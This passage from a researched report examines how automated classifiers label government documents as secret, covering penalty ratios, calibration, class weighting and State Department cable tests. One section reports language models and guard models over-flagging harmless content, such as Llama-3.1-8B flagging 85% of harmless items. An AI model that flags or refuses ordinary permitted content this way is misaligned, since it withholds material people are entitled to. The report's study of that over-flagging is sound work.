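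Reviewers also make mistakes. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) includes these mistakes in the penalty for review. If reviewers get a share e of the documents wrong, the total penalty is R plus e times the penalty for the resulting errors. For a document in the middle group, that is 0.5 + 3.4e, compared with 0.95 for labeling it without review. Review stops being worthwhile once reviewers are wrong about 13% of the time.

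That calculation assumes that reviewers are as likely to miss a secret as to over-label a harmless document. If they err only by over-labeling, review is worthwhile as long as they wrongly restrict less than about 47% of the harmless documents they read. Because officials tend to over-label, an agency should measure that rate before relying on review to reduce over-labeling.

Singh and colleagues tested a related method on 15 datasets covering topics such as loan defaults, card fraud and equipment failure. None involved secrecy. They report that review could be worth up to 4.35 times the cost of a false alarm, although with accurate probabilities it could never be worth more than the cost of one false alarm. That excess suggests that the classifiers' probabilities were wrong and that reviewers were partly correcting for the errors. The size of the savings is also uncertain, because the paper's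 table and text give different costs for the same threshold method.

The penalty for sending a document to review is unlikely to stay fixed as the workload grows. According to Lawrence, the Air Force told contractors in August 2026 that the Defense Department had a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. If 15% of them fell into the undecided band, as in the example, people would have to read 21 million pages. Rushed reviewers make more errors, and documents usually stay closed while they await review, so a long queue can restrict information that nobody has decided to restrict.

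### What a missed secret costs

The formula can't supply the costs, and neither can the data. Zhang and Hu (2013), in *A New Strategy of Cost-Free Learning in the Class Imbalance Problem*, propose a method for cases where the costs of errors and reviews are unknown. It chooses thresholds that make a classifier's decisions as informative as possible about the true categories, then works out which costs would have led to the same thresholds. Zhang and Hu call these costs objective because they come purely from the data. But the data reflect only how common secrets are and how well the classifier finds them, not how much harm a disclosure would do. An archive with ten secrets about troop movements could produce the same cost ratio as one with ten secrets about a minister's personal habits.

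A single ratio for a whole archive is crude for the same reason. Each record can have its own penalties and therefore its own threshold, as *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes. Suppose two documents each have a 5% chance of being sensitive. One might name a living informant, at a ratio of 500 to 1, and the other might reveal an old negotiating position, at 10 to 1. Their thresholds are about 0.2% and 9%, so the system should label the first and leave the second open. An agency that applies the informant's ratio to everything will over-label documents like the second, even if that ratio is right for informants.

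Unlabeled facts that are harmless on their own may also reveal a secret together, an idea lawyers call the mosaic theory. David Pozen's 2005 note in the Yale Law Journal describes how central the theory became to disputes over government information after the September 11 attacks. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, says the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but people usually offer it as an argument. As an argument it is hard to refute, because almost any fact could help reveal a secret when combined with others.

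In the worked example at 49 to 1, labeling the bottom 8,000 documents would incur a penalty of 7,960, while leaving them open incurs 1,960 for missed secrets. Labeling the whole group would make sense only if combinations of documents that look harmless one at a time added at least 6,000 to the penalty for leaving them open. That would take more than 122 extra secrets, each as serious as the others. Combinations could reveal that many in a file on a single weapons program, where every page concerns the same few facts. Anyone who makes the same claim about a mixed archive of embassy correspondence should have to explain where the extra secrets would come from.

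Even when documents form a mosaic, revealing together what none reveals alone, an agency seldom needs to restrict all of them. Withholding one may be enough to protect the sensitive information, and officials can classify only the compilation. The harm from releasing a document also depends on what is already public. A page may add nothing if it repeats public facts, but one that was safe to release last year may now supply the missing information. Checking what is already public is therefore better than lowering the threshold for restricting every document.

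### What over-labeling costs

Nobody has good figures for C_over. Lauren Harper of the Knight First Amendment Institute writes that there are no reliable metrics on the size or cost of the classification system. *Bad Idea*, a 2019 opinion piece from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites an estimate of $10 billion for classifying and storing some 95 million documents in a single year, as of 2012. It infers that much of this money was wasted but doesn't count how many of the documents deserved their labels.

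The estimate is about $105 per document. If that were the whole cost of an over-label, then in the worked example any secret worth more than about $21,000 would justify labeling all 10,000 documents. Most military secrets would be worth far more than that, so the case for restraint depends on consequences of over-labeling that a storage budget doesn't include.

One effect of over-labeling is that people who need the information don't get it. According to the same opinion piece, the 9/11 Commission criticized agencies for behaving as if they owned the information they collected. In January 2000, the National Security Agency had information that would have helped to identify Nawaf al-Hazmi, later one of the hijackers. The agency did not distribute it, and nobody elsewhere asked for it.

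The information in this case may well have deserved protection from the public, although the case is often used as an argument against overclassification. It shows that restricting information can do harm even when the label is correct, which the formula has so far left out. Elkan warns that all harms have to be measured from the same baseline. C_miss should therefore be the harm from leaving a secret open minus the harm from correctly restricting it. Suppose a leak would do 49 units of harm, but a label that keeps the information from colleagues who need it would do 40. The net harm of a miss is then 9, and the threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.10. At that threshold, the middle 1,500 documents should stay open. A label that still lets those colleagues read the document would be better than either choice.

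The Pentagon now describes over-labeling partly as a security problem. In the October 2026 memo that launched its AI classification pilot, it said that incorrect classifications burden national security systems and trap "vital data in stovepipes", according to Lawrence. By November 24 the department was rolling out the system to help it manage a growing volume of classified material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). If the system's designers penalize over-labeling only trivially, it could recreate the problem described in the memo.

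Over-labeling can also lead people to take labels less seriously. Justice Potter Stewart made this argument in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, the 1971 U.S. Supreme Court case over the government's attempt to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. "When everything is classified, then nothing is classified," he wrote, because cynical or careless people start to disregard the system. Stewart was giving his view of human nature and had no measurements to support it, but it is plausible that staff who see a lunch menu marked Secret will take less care with the next document marked Secret.

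If he was right, even a very large cost ratio may not justify labeling everything. In the worked example, labeling the bottom 8,000 documents protects 40 more secrets, but all 415 secrets then carry the same label as 9,585 harmless documents. If the resulting carelessness exposes even 10% of the secrets, about 42 get out, more than the extra labels protected. Raising C_miss doesn't help, because it raises the penalty for those leaks too. The formula treats each document separately and omits this effect unless the agency adds it to C_over.

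### When over-labeling is a fault

Finding that 1,625 of 2,000 labels are wrong doesn't by itself show that the system is too cautious. Applying all 2,000 was the right decision if the probabilities are accurate and the penalty ratio is between 19 and 199. If the system is at fault, either the probabilities or the ratio must be wrong, and an auditor can check the probabilities first.

With a threshold of 0.02 and accurate probabilities, every labeled document has at least a 2% chance of being sensitive, so in a large collection at least about 2% of the labeled documents should be sensitive. If only one in 1,000 is, the classifier's scores are too high, perhaps because of how its developers trained it. A stricter test is to have reviewers reread documents that scored just above the threshold, where inflated scores do the most damage. About 2% of those should be sensitive. The reviewers need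 to judge the documents afresh instead of relying on old labels.

If the scores pass, the dispute is about the ratio, which the agency should have to state and justify. In the example, the agency can defend all 1,625 wrong labels at a ratio of 20 to 1, but only 200 at 10 to 1.

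## How does an unequal penalty distort a classifier's scores?

A classifier's scores can be too high because its developers built the penalty for missed secrets into its training. An agency that then lowers its threshold as well applies the penalty twice.

### Measuring calibration

To check a classifier's calibration, an evaluator takes documents that it did not train on, sorts them into bins by score, and compares the average score in each bin with the share of documents that are really sensitive. A reliability diagram plots these two numbers against each other. With the scores on the horizontal axis, a calibrated classifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean that the scores are too high. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 documents:

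| Documents in bin | Average score | Sensitive documents | Real share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.05 | 14 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap across bins, weighted by bin size. Here it is 0.7 × 0.03 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.071, so the scores are off by about seven percentage points on average.

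A low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model has no calibration error if it always states the same confidence and that number equals its overall accuracy. Of the 1,000 documents above, 104 are sensitive, so a classifier that gave every document a score of 0.104 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores wouldn't distinguish sensitive documents from the others.

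The average can also hide errors near a low threshold. Evaluators often use ten equal bins, which put every score from 0 to 0.1 in the same bin. In the earlier example of 10,000 documents, 9,500 have a true probability of either 0.005 or 0.05. If a classifier scored all of those at 0.03 and scored the other 500 correctly, its ECE would be only 0.017, yet a system with a threshold of 0.02 would label every document. An agency with a threshold that low needs narrow bins around it.

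### The penalty inside the training

Developers train many classifiers by minimizing log loss. If q is the score, the loss is −log q for a sensitive document and −log(1 − q) for a harmless one. Over many documents with the same true probability p of being sensitive, the average loss is lowest when q equals p, so ordinary log loss pushes scores toward p.

A developer who wants fewer missed secrets can multiply the loss on sensitive examples by a weight w. The average loss becomes

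−wp log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q).

It is lowest where wp / q = (1 − p) / (1 − q), which gives

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a document is sensitive divided by the probability that it isn't. Weighting multiplies the odds by w. A document with a 0.02 probability has odds of 1 to 49, so a weight of 49 makes the odds even and the score 0.5. The three groups from the earlier example would score as follows:

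| Documents | True probability | Score with w = 49 | Labeled at 0.5? | Labeled at 0.02? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.005 | 0.20 | No | Yes |
| 1,500 | 0.05 | 0.72 | Yes | Yes |
| 500 | 0.6 | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |

At a threshold of 0.5, the system labels 2,000 documents, the same ones that a calibrated classifier would label at 0.02, so the weight alone doesn't cause excessive labeling. Excessive labeling occurs when an operator reads the scores as probabilities and lowers the threshold to 0.02 because a missed secret is 49 times as bad as an over-label. The effective ratio is then 49 × 49, or 2,401 to 1, equivalent to a threshold of about 0.0004 for a calibrated classifier. The system labels all 10,000 documents, and the number labeled wrongly rises from 1,625 to 9,585, although everyone involved may believe that the ratio is 49 to 1.

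This can happen without anyone making an obvious mistake. Developers often rebalance training data because one category is rare. If 2% of an archive is sensitive, a developer can make the two categories equal by including each sensitive document 49 times. This method, called oversampling, adds the same terms to the loss as a weight of 49. The developer may see it as a technical fix unrelated to the harm from a leak. A policy office then sets the threshold at 0.02, and an inspector who checks the settings sees that the threshold matches the official ratio.

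Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, derived the formula and tested it on 112,120 chest X-rays, fewer than 2% of which showed pneumonia. They trained some neural networks with both classes weighted equally and others with pneumonia weighted 9 to 1 or 99 to 1. The equally weighted networks gave calibrated scores, while the others gave inflated scores that closely followed the formula's curve. But each score was an average over 80 networks, which tends to improve calibration, so a single network might follow the curve less closely.

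### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have tested rebalancing more thoroughly than anyone has for sensitivity labels. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, used records of 3,369 premenopausal women who had surgery for an ovarian tumor. About 20% of the tumors were malignant. The researchers trained logistic regression models, which add up weighted facts about a patient, on 2,695 of the records and tested them on the other 674. They either left the training data unchanged or balanced it by copying malignant cases, discarding benign ones (undersampling), or creating artificial malignant cases that lie between real ones (SMOTE).

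Balancing did not help the models distinguish malignant tumors from benign ones. In every version, a randomly chosen malignant case had a 79% to 80% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen benign one. But the balanced models greatly overestimated the risk. Their calibration intercepts, which measure the average error in the logarithm of the odds, ranged from −1.32 to −1.50, compared with about 0.05 without balancing, so balancing inflated the odds by a factor of roughly 3.7 to 4.5. The training data had 4.2 benign tumors for each malignant one, so the formula predicts a factor of 4.2.

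The researchers also ran 24 simulated scenarios 2,000 times each. When only 1% of patients had the condition, balancing typically inflated the odds by a factor of 90 or more; the formula gives 99. In many archives, secrets may also make up only about 1% of documents.

Hospitals could have caught the extra cancers by lowering the threshold instead of balancing the data. With the original data and a threshold of 0.5, the models found only about 30% of the malignant tumors. Lowering the threshold to 0.192, the share of malignant cases in the training data, raised that to around 70%, with about as many false alarms as balancing. If doctors instead applied a threshold of 0.3 or higher to the balanced models' inflated scores, the result by the study's measure was worse than treating nobody, because the harm from unnecessary treatment outweighed the benefit.

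That study covered one simple type of model. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) tried the same three balancing methods on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients and several types of model, including neural networks. Balancing again did not generally improve the models' ability to tell patients apart, and it usually made the probabilities worse. The damage varied a lot, though. On one dataset where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, the formula predicts that copying cases should multiply the odds by 24. XGBoost, which combines decision trees, multiplied them by about 26, while AutoGluon, which tries out and combines several kinds of model, multiplied them by only about four.

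Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found even less damage from weights. Across five datasets and two methods based on decision trees, weighting raised the average ECE only from 0.052 to 0.058, while undersampling raised it to 0.186. Liu concludes that the harm comes from altering the data and not from reweighting the loss. That seems doubtful, because copying cases also alters the data and did little damage in these tests (0.064). Weighting more likely did little damage because four of the five datasets had at most 3.2 common cases for each rare one, so the weights were small. Some tree methods also keep splitting the training data until each final group contains only one category, and a weight can't change the score of a group that contains only harmless cases. The formula is therefore a good guide to models that minimize log loss smoothly, but an agency should measure the inflation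 in its own model.

Weights may also make a classifier learn less. At a weight of 99, documents with true probabilities of 0.3 and 0.6 should score about 0.98 and 0.99, so telling them apart barely reduces the training loss. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared training networks with a 99-to-1 weight to training them without one and adjusting their scores afterwards. The second method did better even on the weighted loss, by 1.4% to 7% for four chest diseases and by 15% and 27% in two tests on everyday images. The final decisions improved less, and for two of the diseases not at all. These were tasks with many categories, and earlier work on yes-or-no tasks had found little difference. Still, these results give an agency no reason to put the penalty into the training rather than the threshold, where people can see it.

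### Language models as labelers

An agency can also ask a language model whether a text is sensitive instead of training its own classifier. The closest tests are about harmful content. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) gave six general-purpose models about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven existing benchmarks and asked whether to flag each one.

The models erred in opposite directions. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. One harmless item Llama flagged was a person's remark that coming out to their parents had been hard but freeing. A version of Llama further trained to reason before answering flagged about 17% of the harmless items, so the underlying model alone doesn't determine this tendency. Two OpenAI models Hu ran for comparison, gpt-4.1-mini and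 gpt-5.4-mini, missed more than they over-flagged. Over-flagging is therefore not a general trait of language models, at least not of these mostly small ones.

Even so, gpt-5.4-mini flagged 9.7% of the harmless items and caught 81% of the harmful ones. At those rates, if 2% of a 10,000-item collection were harmful, it would flag about 950 harmless items and 161 harmful ones.

The wording of the prompt can also change the direction of the error. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", the error reversed direction in four of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark tested. An agency's test results may therefore not apply if it deploys a different prompt from the one it tested.

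Hu also tested four guard models, which are language models trained specifically to screen content. On average they raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but two of them, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma, missed 35% and 50% of the harmful items. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 datasets and found most of them overconfident. The lowest average ECE was 0.144 for users' prompts and 0.114 for chatbots' responses. Some guard models reacted strongly to single words. Llama-Guard gave a blank prompt a 76% probability of being safe, but gave the one-word prompt "unsafe" only 18%.

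Overconfidence differs from the inflation that a weight causes. An overconfident model's scores are too close to 0 as well as too close to 1, so with a low threshold it can miss secrets. Suppose such a model gives a document a 0.001 probability of being sensitive, and temperature scaling, the standard correction, divides the logarithm of the odds by 3. The corrected probability is about 0.09. At a threshold of 0.02, the system would leave the document open before the correction and label it sensitive afterwards. Hu found that all six general-purpose models needed this kind of correction, with divisors from 2.7 to 9.0. The correction changed none of their decisions, but only because the threshold in that test was 0.5.

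The model computes these probabilities internally when choosing which answer to print. Many commercial services don't reveal them, so users often ask the model to state its confidence instead. The reliability of that stated confidence varies greatly between models. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions, Claude Opus 4.6's stated confidence closely matched how often it was right, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's had almost no relationship to its accuracy. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), which tested models on sorting texts into categories, reports median ECEs of 0.066 to 0.075 for three recent Claude models and more than 0.157 for the other 16 language models.

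Poorly calibrated confidence scores can still contain useful information. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the stated confidence of the four models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.16 to 0.27. Mapping each stated level to the accuracy observed at that level reduced the error to between 0.005 and 0.032. The stated levels were on the wrong scale, but the models were correct more often when their stated confidence was higher.

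Stated confidence is also too coarse when the penalties are very unequal. A scale from 1 to 10, like the one in Hu's prompt, has no value for a 2% chance that a document is secret. The model can only label the document harmless with a confidence of 9 or 10, and the threshold falls between those two scores.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) train a second, simpler model to predict whether the language model is wrong, based on the language model's internal probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it reports missing evidence or an unclear policy. If an error seems likely enough, the item goes to a person. But their penalty formula weighs every wrong decision equally, so an agency would have to set separate penalties for missed secrets and over-labels before using it.

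### Repairing the scores

If a known weight caused the inflation, the agency can reverse the formula:

p = q / (q + w(1 − q)).

With a weight of 49, the formula converts a score of 0.5 back to 0.02. This correction needs an accurate record of the weight but no new data, and Caplin and colleagues found that it restored calibration in their X-ray networks. The agency could also leave the scores uncorrected and keep the threshold at 0.5. But the correction works only if the weight changed the model's scores according to the formula. Liu found that this kind of correction fails after SMOTE, because the artificial cases change what a typical rare case looks like as well as how many there are.

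When the formula doesn't fit, the agency has to learn the correction from labeled documents kept out of training. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, one that shifts all the odds and one that stretches or compresses them, so it needs fairly little data but fails if the true relationship has another shape. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, warn that it may be appropriate after undersampling only if it would also have worked on a model trained on all the data. Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. It fits a staircase instead of a curve, so it is more flexible but more likely to follow chance patterns in a small sample. In Liu's tests, with 30% of the training data set aside for calibration, the two methods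 cut the ECE after SMOTE from 0.061 to 0.021 and 0.025.

Temperature scaling can't correct the distortion from a weighted penalty, because it stretches or compresses the log-odds without shifting them. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5 at any temperature, so if a weight has raised a document's score to 0.5 when its true probability is 0.02, temperature scaling won't lower it.

The documents used for the repair also have to resemble the ones the system will label. Hu fitted the temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, and the models' calibration error fell to between a third and a sixth of its original size. Liu and colleagues fitted it on one benchmark and applied it to others, and the average error on prompts barely fell, from 0.285 to 0.263 for Llama-Guard and from 0.144 to 0.140 for WildGuard, another guard model. The repair sample also needs a realistic share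 of sensitive documents. If someone balances it for convenience, so that half of its documents are sensitive, the repaired classifier will overestimate how common such documents are and its scores will be inflated again.

Checking whether scores match true rates near a low threshold requires reviewing many documents. Suppose reviewers reread 1,000 documents that scored close to 0.02 and find 20 sensitive ones. The true rate could still plausibly be from about 1% to 3%. As thresholds, those two rates correspond to penalty ratios of about 99 to 1 and 32 to 1.

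### Calibrated to the wrong labels

All these methods treat the reference labels as correct. That was reasonable in the ovarian cancer study, because surgeons had removed the tumors and laboratories had examined the tissue. No comparable test exists for whether a paragraph should be secret, and a classifier can be perfectly calibrated to reviewers who overclassify. Reviewers would restrict 30% of the documents that such a classifier scores at 0.30, but perhaps only 10% need to be restricted.

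With a low threshold, even a small bias among reviewers can be enough to restrict everything. Suppose reviewers catch every sensitive document but also wrongly restrict a share f of the harmless ones, at random. A classifier calibrated to their decisions gives a document with a true probability of p a score of

p + f(1 − p).

That score can never be lower than f. If reviewers wrongly restrict 2% of harmless documents, no document scores below 0.02, and a system with that threshold labels the whole archive, even though its reliability diagram would look perfect. Real mistakes are unlikely to be random, so the inflation would probably be concentrated in subjects that reviewers habitually restrict, such as the accident reports in the earlier example.

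Recalibrating on more decisions from the same reviewers can't fix this, because it pulls the scores toward those decisions. Agreement among judges may not help either. Hu had two language models relabel 150 items under each benchmark's own policy, and they largely agreed with the benchmark's labels. Their agreement shows that Hu translated the labels faithfully, but not that the policies' boundaries were in the right place.

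Reviewers' caution can also cause the penalty to be applied an extra time. If reviewers restrict every document with at least a 2% chance of being sensitive, they have already applied a penalty ratio of 49 to 1. A classifier trained on their decisions predicts whether they would restrict a document, so a threshold of 0.5 reproduces that ratio. If an agency sets the threshold at 0.02, it restricts every document that the reviewers had even a 2% chance of restricting. To choose the right threshold, the agency has to know how cautious its reviewers were, which again requires a fresh reading of a sample.

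## How cautious are the document-labeling systems that have been tested?

Researchers and agencies have published only a few tests of software that labels government documents, and the results don't show that such software generally over-labels. In the most informative test, by the State Department, the software wrongly cleared about twice as many documents as it wrongly withheld, and it left more than a third of all documents for people to decide. But these tests mainly measure whether software agrees with human decisions, so they can't detect over-labeling that the software copied from people.

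### A million cables from the 1970s

Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, studied 981,083 State Department cables, the official messages between Washington and its posts abroad. The officials who wrote them had marked about 38% Unclassified, 29% Limited Official Use, 28% Confidential and 6% Secret. The software had to predict each cable's marking using only information available before it was sent: the text, subject line, keywords, topic codes, responsible office, sender and recipient. The researchers tried twelve types of classifier and combined the best seven into an ensemble that used weighted voting. They always tested the ensemble on cables excluded from its training.

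Their main result is that the software can find 90% of classified cables with less than 11% false positives. "Classified" here includes Limited Official Use, a mark for information that officials did not consider a danger to national security. The 11% is the share of flagged cables that were actually unclassified, or one minus the precision of 89.1%. The false positive rate in the usual sense, the share of unclassified cables that the software flagged, was about 19%.

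The lower figure depends heavily on the share of cables that are sensitive, which was 62% in this collection. If the software had the same error rates in an archive of 10,000 documents with only 200 sensitive ones, it would find 180 of the 200 but also flag about 1,860 harmless documents. In that case, 91% of its flags would be wrong.

The results also changed with the definition of a secret:

| Marks that counted as sensitive | Sensitive cables found | Other cables flagged |
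|---|---|---|
| Limited Official Use, Confidential, Secret | 90% | 19% |
| Confidential, Secret | 78% | 8% |
| Secret only | 62% | 1% |
| Confidential, Secret (Limited Official Use left out of the test) | 92% | 6% |

The software did best when the researchers left out Limited Official Use, which had no clear definition. History Lab (2025), a Columbia University project that builds tools for historical research, still cites 93% accuracy at predicting classification, which matches the 92.9% from this easiest version of the task. An agency can't leave out its ambiguous documents, so the figure is weak evidence of how the software would do on a whole archive.

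Overall, this software was not especially cautious. Under the broadest definition of "sensitive", it missed about 61,000 sensitive cables and flagged almost 70,000 unclassified ones. When only Confidential and Secret cables counted as sensitive, it missed about 73,000 and over-labeled about 50,000. The researchers chose their methods for overall performance and did not penalize missed secrets more heavily than false alarms. They could have made the software more cautious. Using only the sender and recipient, for example, it could find 95% of the sensitive cables, but a third of the cables it flagged were then not sensitive.

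A prediction counted as correct if it matched the mark in the State Department's database, even if an official had overclassified the cable. Souza and colleagues also found hundreds of cables wrongly entered as unclassified among those that the software scored as most likely to be classified. One was a report on the Japanese government's sensitivity about American inspections of its nuclear facilities, and its text showed that it had originally been Confidential. The software was right about that cable, but its answer counted as over-labeling in the test.

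In other cases, officials had received a cable as Secret and forwarded it as unclassified. One such cable reported what Lebanese Christian leaders had said about ceasefire talks. Some cables had been unclassified from the start, but people with security clearances told the researchers that these would have been highly sensitive at the time. One repeated what an informant had told American diplomats in Cyprus about the kidnapping of the president's son.

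A Secret cable about a hotel booking in Egypt is harder to judge. It records only that the embassy had reserved rooms for two men for a week and would send someone to meet them. The cable could simply be overclassified, or the men could have been on a sensitive mission it does not mention. Neither software nor a person could tell which from the cable alone.

Souza and colleagues conclude that a model can't be more accurate than the consistency of its data allows. This is true of measured accuracy, because if officials would disagree about one cable in ten, no model can match all their marks. But a model's real accuracy could be higher than its score, because training on many decisions can average out random mistakes, as may have happened with the Japanese cable. Training can't average out a mistake that most officials make in the same direction, and overclassification is probably that kind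 of mistake.

The researchers had never seen a controlled experiment on how often officials agree about what to classify, and they called for double-blind tests. Without such tests, nobody can say whether a system that finds 90% of the sensitive cables does better or worse than a second official would.

The test leaves out many of the cables that would have been worst to release. The collection contains no Top Secret cables, and the government was still withholding the text of about 410,000 others, many of them to protect personal information. Another 128,000 or so had no usable text in the database, and Secret cables were more than three times as likely as less sensitive ones to be in this group.

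### The State Department's declassification model

The State Department later built a model for a different decision, whether a 25-year-old cable still needs protection. Reviewers used to click through more than 100,000 cables a year and released nearly all of them. Staff trained the model on reviewers' decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then compared its output with reviewers' decisions about 78,023 cables from 1997. The first runs matched the reviewers' decisions only 50% to 60% of the time, partly because of problems in how the data was structured.

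The final version gives each cable a score from 0 to 1. In the 1997 test, it cleared cables that scored below 0.01, withheld those above 0.90 and left the rest undecided. The State Department's *Piloting Machine Learning for Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Requests* (2023) gives the raw counts for the cables the system cleared or withheld. The undecided counts below are approximations calculated from the department's statement that 3.47% of all the cables were exempt from declassification.

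| Reviewers' decision | Model cleared | Model undecided | Model withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exempt** | 346 | about 1,640 | 719 |
| **Not exempt** | 48,361 | about 26,790 | 164 |

The model was correct in 99.29% of its decisions to clear and 81.43% of its decisions to withhold, according to Jeffery Charlston, who runs the division that reviews the cables. He gave these figures in Perspectives on History (2023), the magazine of the American Historical Association, and described the model as "overprotective" by design. A records official from the National Institutes of Health drew a similar conclusion from the error rates at a public meeting that September. The official's remarks are in the transcript of the *FOIA Advisory Committee Meeting* (2023) from the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), the federal ombudsman for freedom of information.

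The model wrongly cleared 346 exempt cables and wrongly withheld 164 harmless ones. The error rates among cleared and withheld cables give the opposite impression because the model cleared 55 times as many cables as it withheld, so even a tiny error rate among the cleared cables produced more errors. It wrongly withheld about 0.2% of all harmless cables and wrongly cleared about 13% of all exempt ones.

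Charlston is right in another sense. The model cleared a cable only if its score was extremely low, and it sent the rest to people to decide or confirm. About 61% of the exempt cables were in the undecided group. This caution took reviewers' time but did not by itself keep harmless cables closed.

The two cutoffs also imply how much worse it is to release an exempt cable than to withhold a harmless one, although the department hasn't stated a ratio. By the rule for setting an undecided band, cutoffs of 0.01 and 0.90 make sense if releasing an exempt cable is as bad as having to do 100 reviews and withholding a harmless one is as bad as having to do 10. The first error would then be 10 times as bad as the second, which is a fairly mild ratio. It is only a rough guide to what officials wanted, because people reread every cable above the upper cutoff anyway. When a department data scientist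 explained the method at the meeting, she gave the lower cutoff as 0.10, which would make the two errors equally bad.

If the scores were accurate probabilities, at least 90% of the cables scored above 0.90 should have been exempt. Only 81% were, so the highest scores were too high. Of the cables scored below 0.01, 0.71% were exempt, which is consistent with the cutoff. An agency that relied on the high scores without human review would therefore withhold more harmless cables than it expected.

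The department also compared the model's overall accuracy of 98.97% with the 96.53% that releasing every cable would have achieved. This makes the model look better than it was, because the first figure covers only the 49,590 cables the model decided, while the second covers all 78,023, including the difficult ones. Releasing all 49,590 would have been correct for 97.85% of them, with 1,065 errors. The model made 510 errors, roughly half as many, which is still a useful improvement.

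"Correct" again meant that the model agreed with the reviewers. Eric Stein, the official who led the project, told the committee that his team had treated past reviews as perfect, which he acknowledged was a risk. Lauren Harper, who then represented the National Security Archive, a group that requests many State Department records, asked whether the department's separate FOIA pilot learned from decisions that requesters had contested. Stein said it didn't, and called the suggestion a great idea.

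However, reviewers' excessive caution can't have distorted these results very much. They withheld only 3.47% of the 1997 cables, so they can't have over-labeled more than that share of the collection. Officials' original stamps could be wrong far more often. A model trained on recent declassification decisions will probably inherit much less over-labeling than one trained on the stamps, at least in an agency whose reviewers release this much.

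### Why people check every withholding

In March 2023 the department began using the model on real work. Reviewers read a sample of the 1998 cables, and staff retrained the model on the results to account for new topics and current sensitivities. The model then took about 20 minutes to score all 121,536 cables. It cleared 72,891 (60%), withheld 1,427 (1%) and left 47,218 (39%) undecided.

The State Department slides show question marks in place of error rates for 1998, because the department no longer had a full human review to compare with the model. If the 1997 rates still applied, the model would have wrongly cleared about 520 cables and wrongly withheld about 265.

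People read all the undecided and withheld cables, but mostly only samples of those the model cleared. The department also ran separate checks for highly classified or sensitive information. Stein told the committee that staff could review every withheld cable because there were so few. Reviewing withheld cables also corrects the most errors for the time spent. In the 1997 test, a reviewer would have had to read about five withheld cables to find one that was harmless, but about 141 cleared cables to find one that was exempt. Checking cleared cables would be equally worthwhile only if releasing an exempt cable were about 26 times as bad as withholding a harmless one.

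According to Perspectives on History, the rule also ensures that a person approves every decision to delay public access, and each cable withheld by mistake helps the data scientists improve the model. Some of the mistakes came from data problems unrelated to the cables' content.

If nobody had checked the withheld cables from 1997, 164 harmless ones would have stayed closed, a small loss in a collection of 78,023. Keeping the undecided cables closed without checking them would have been much worse. The department would have withheld about 26,790 harmless cables, or 36% of all the harmless ones, to protect about 1,640 exempt ones.

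The group has 16 harmless cables for each exempt one. An agency that had no reviewers and considered releasing an exempt cable 49 times as bad as needlessly withholding a harmless one would therefore be right, by its own ratio, to keep the whole group closed. With the same model scores, a system could over-label almost nothing or a third of an archive, depending on whether people read the undecided documents.

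The department will find that harder as the number of cables grows. Charlston expected that his division would have to review more than 650,000 a year by 2030. If the model still left 39% undecided, people would have to read about 250,000, more than twice the whole 1998 collection. Classified emails will add millions more documents, and they vary much more than cables, which follow a standard format.

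By June 2024 the model had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). The department said the model had reduced the volume people had to review by 80%, compared with about 61% for the 1998 cables. It gave no error rates with the 80% figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the model had improved or staff had narrowed the undecided band. If staff narrowed the band without improving the model, the system would make more errors of one kind or the other.

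The State Department's *Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2025) says the department used the model in 2024 on cables from 1999 and was still posting declassified cables from 1997 online. The department was also exploring whether the model could handle other kinds of records. Its projects to use AI for FOIA searches and for matching similar requests were still pilots.

The model also had trouble recognizing when a cable contained another agency's secrets. Stein said it had fewer examples of those to learn from, and Charlston said that they confused the model. The State Department can't release such information without asking the other agency, so it kept using keyword searches to find it. Clearing one of these cables by mistake could be serious even if it contained nothing the State Department itself needed to protect.

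At the 2023 meeting Jason Baron, a professor at the University of Maryland, supported the project but asked what would happen when a 98% accurate model made 20,000 errors in reviewing a million documents. Stein responded by asking whether the department should release nothing instead. His response was reasonable, since human reviewers make mistakes too and the backlog keeps records closed whether or not they are sensitive. But Stein didn't name an error rate he would accept, even when another committee member asked for one.

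### Confidential advice inside the government

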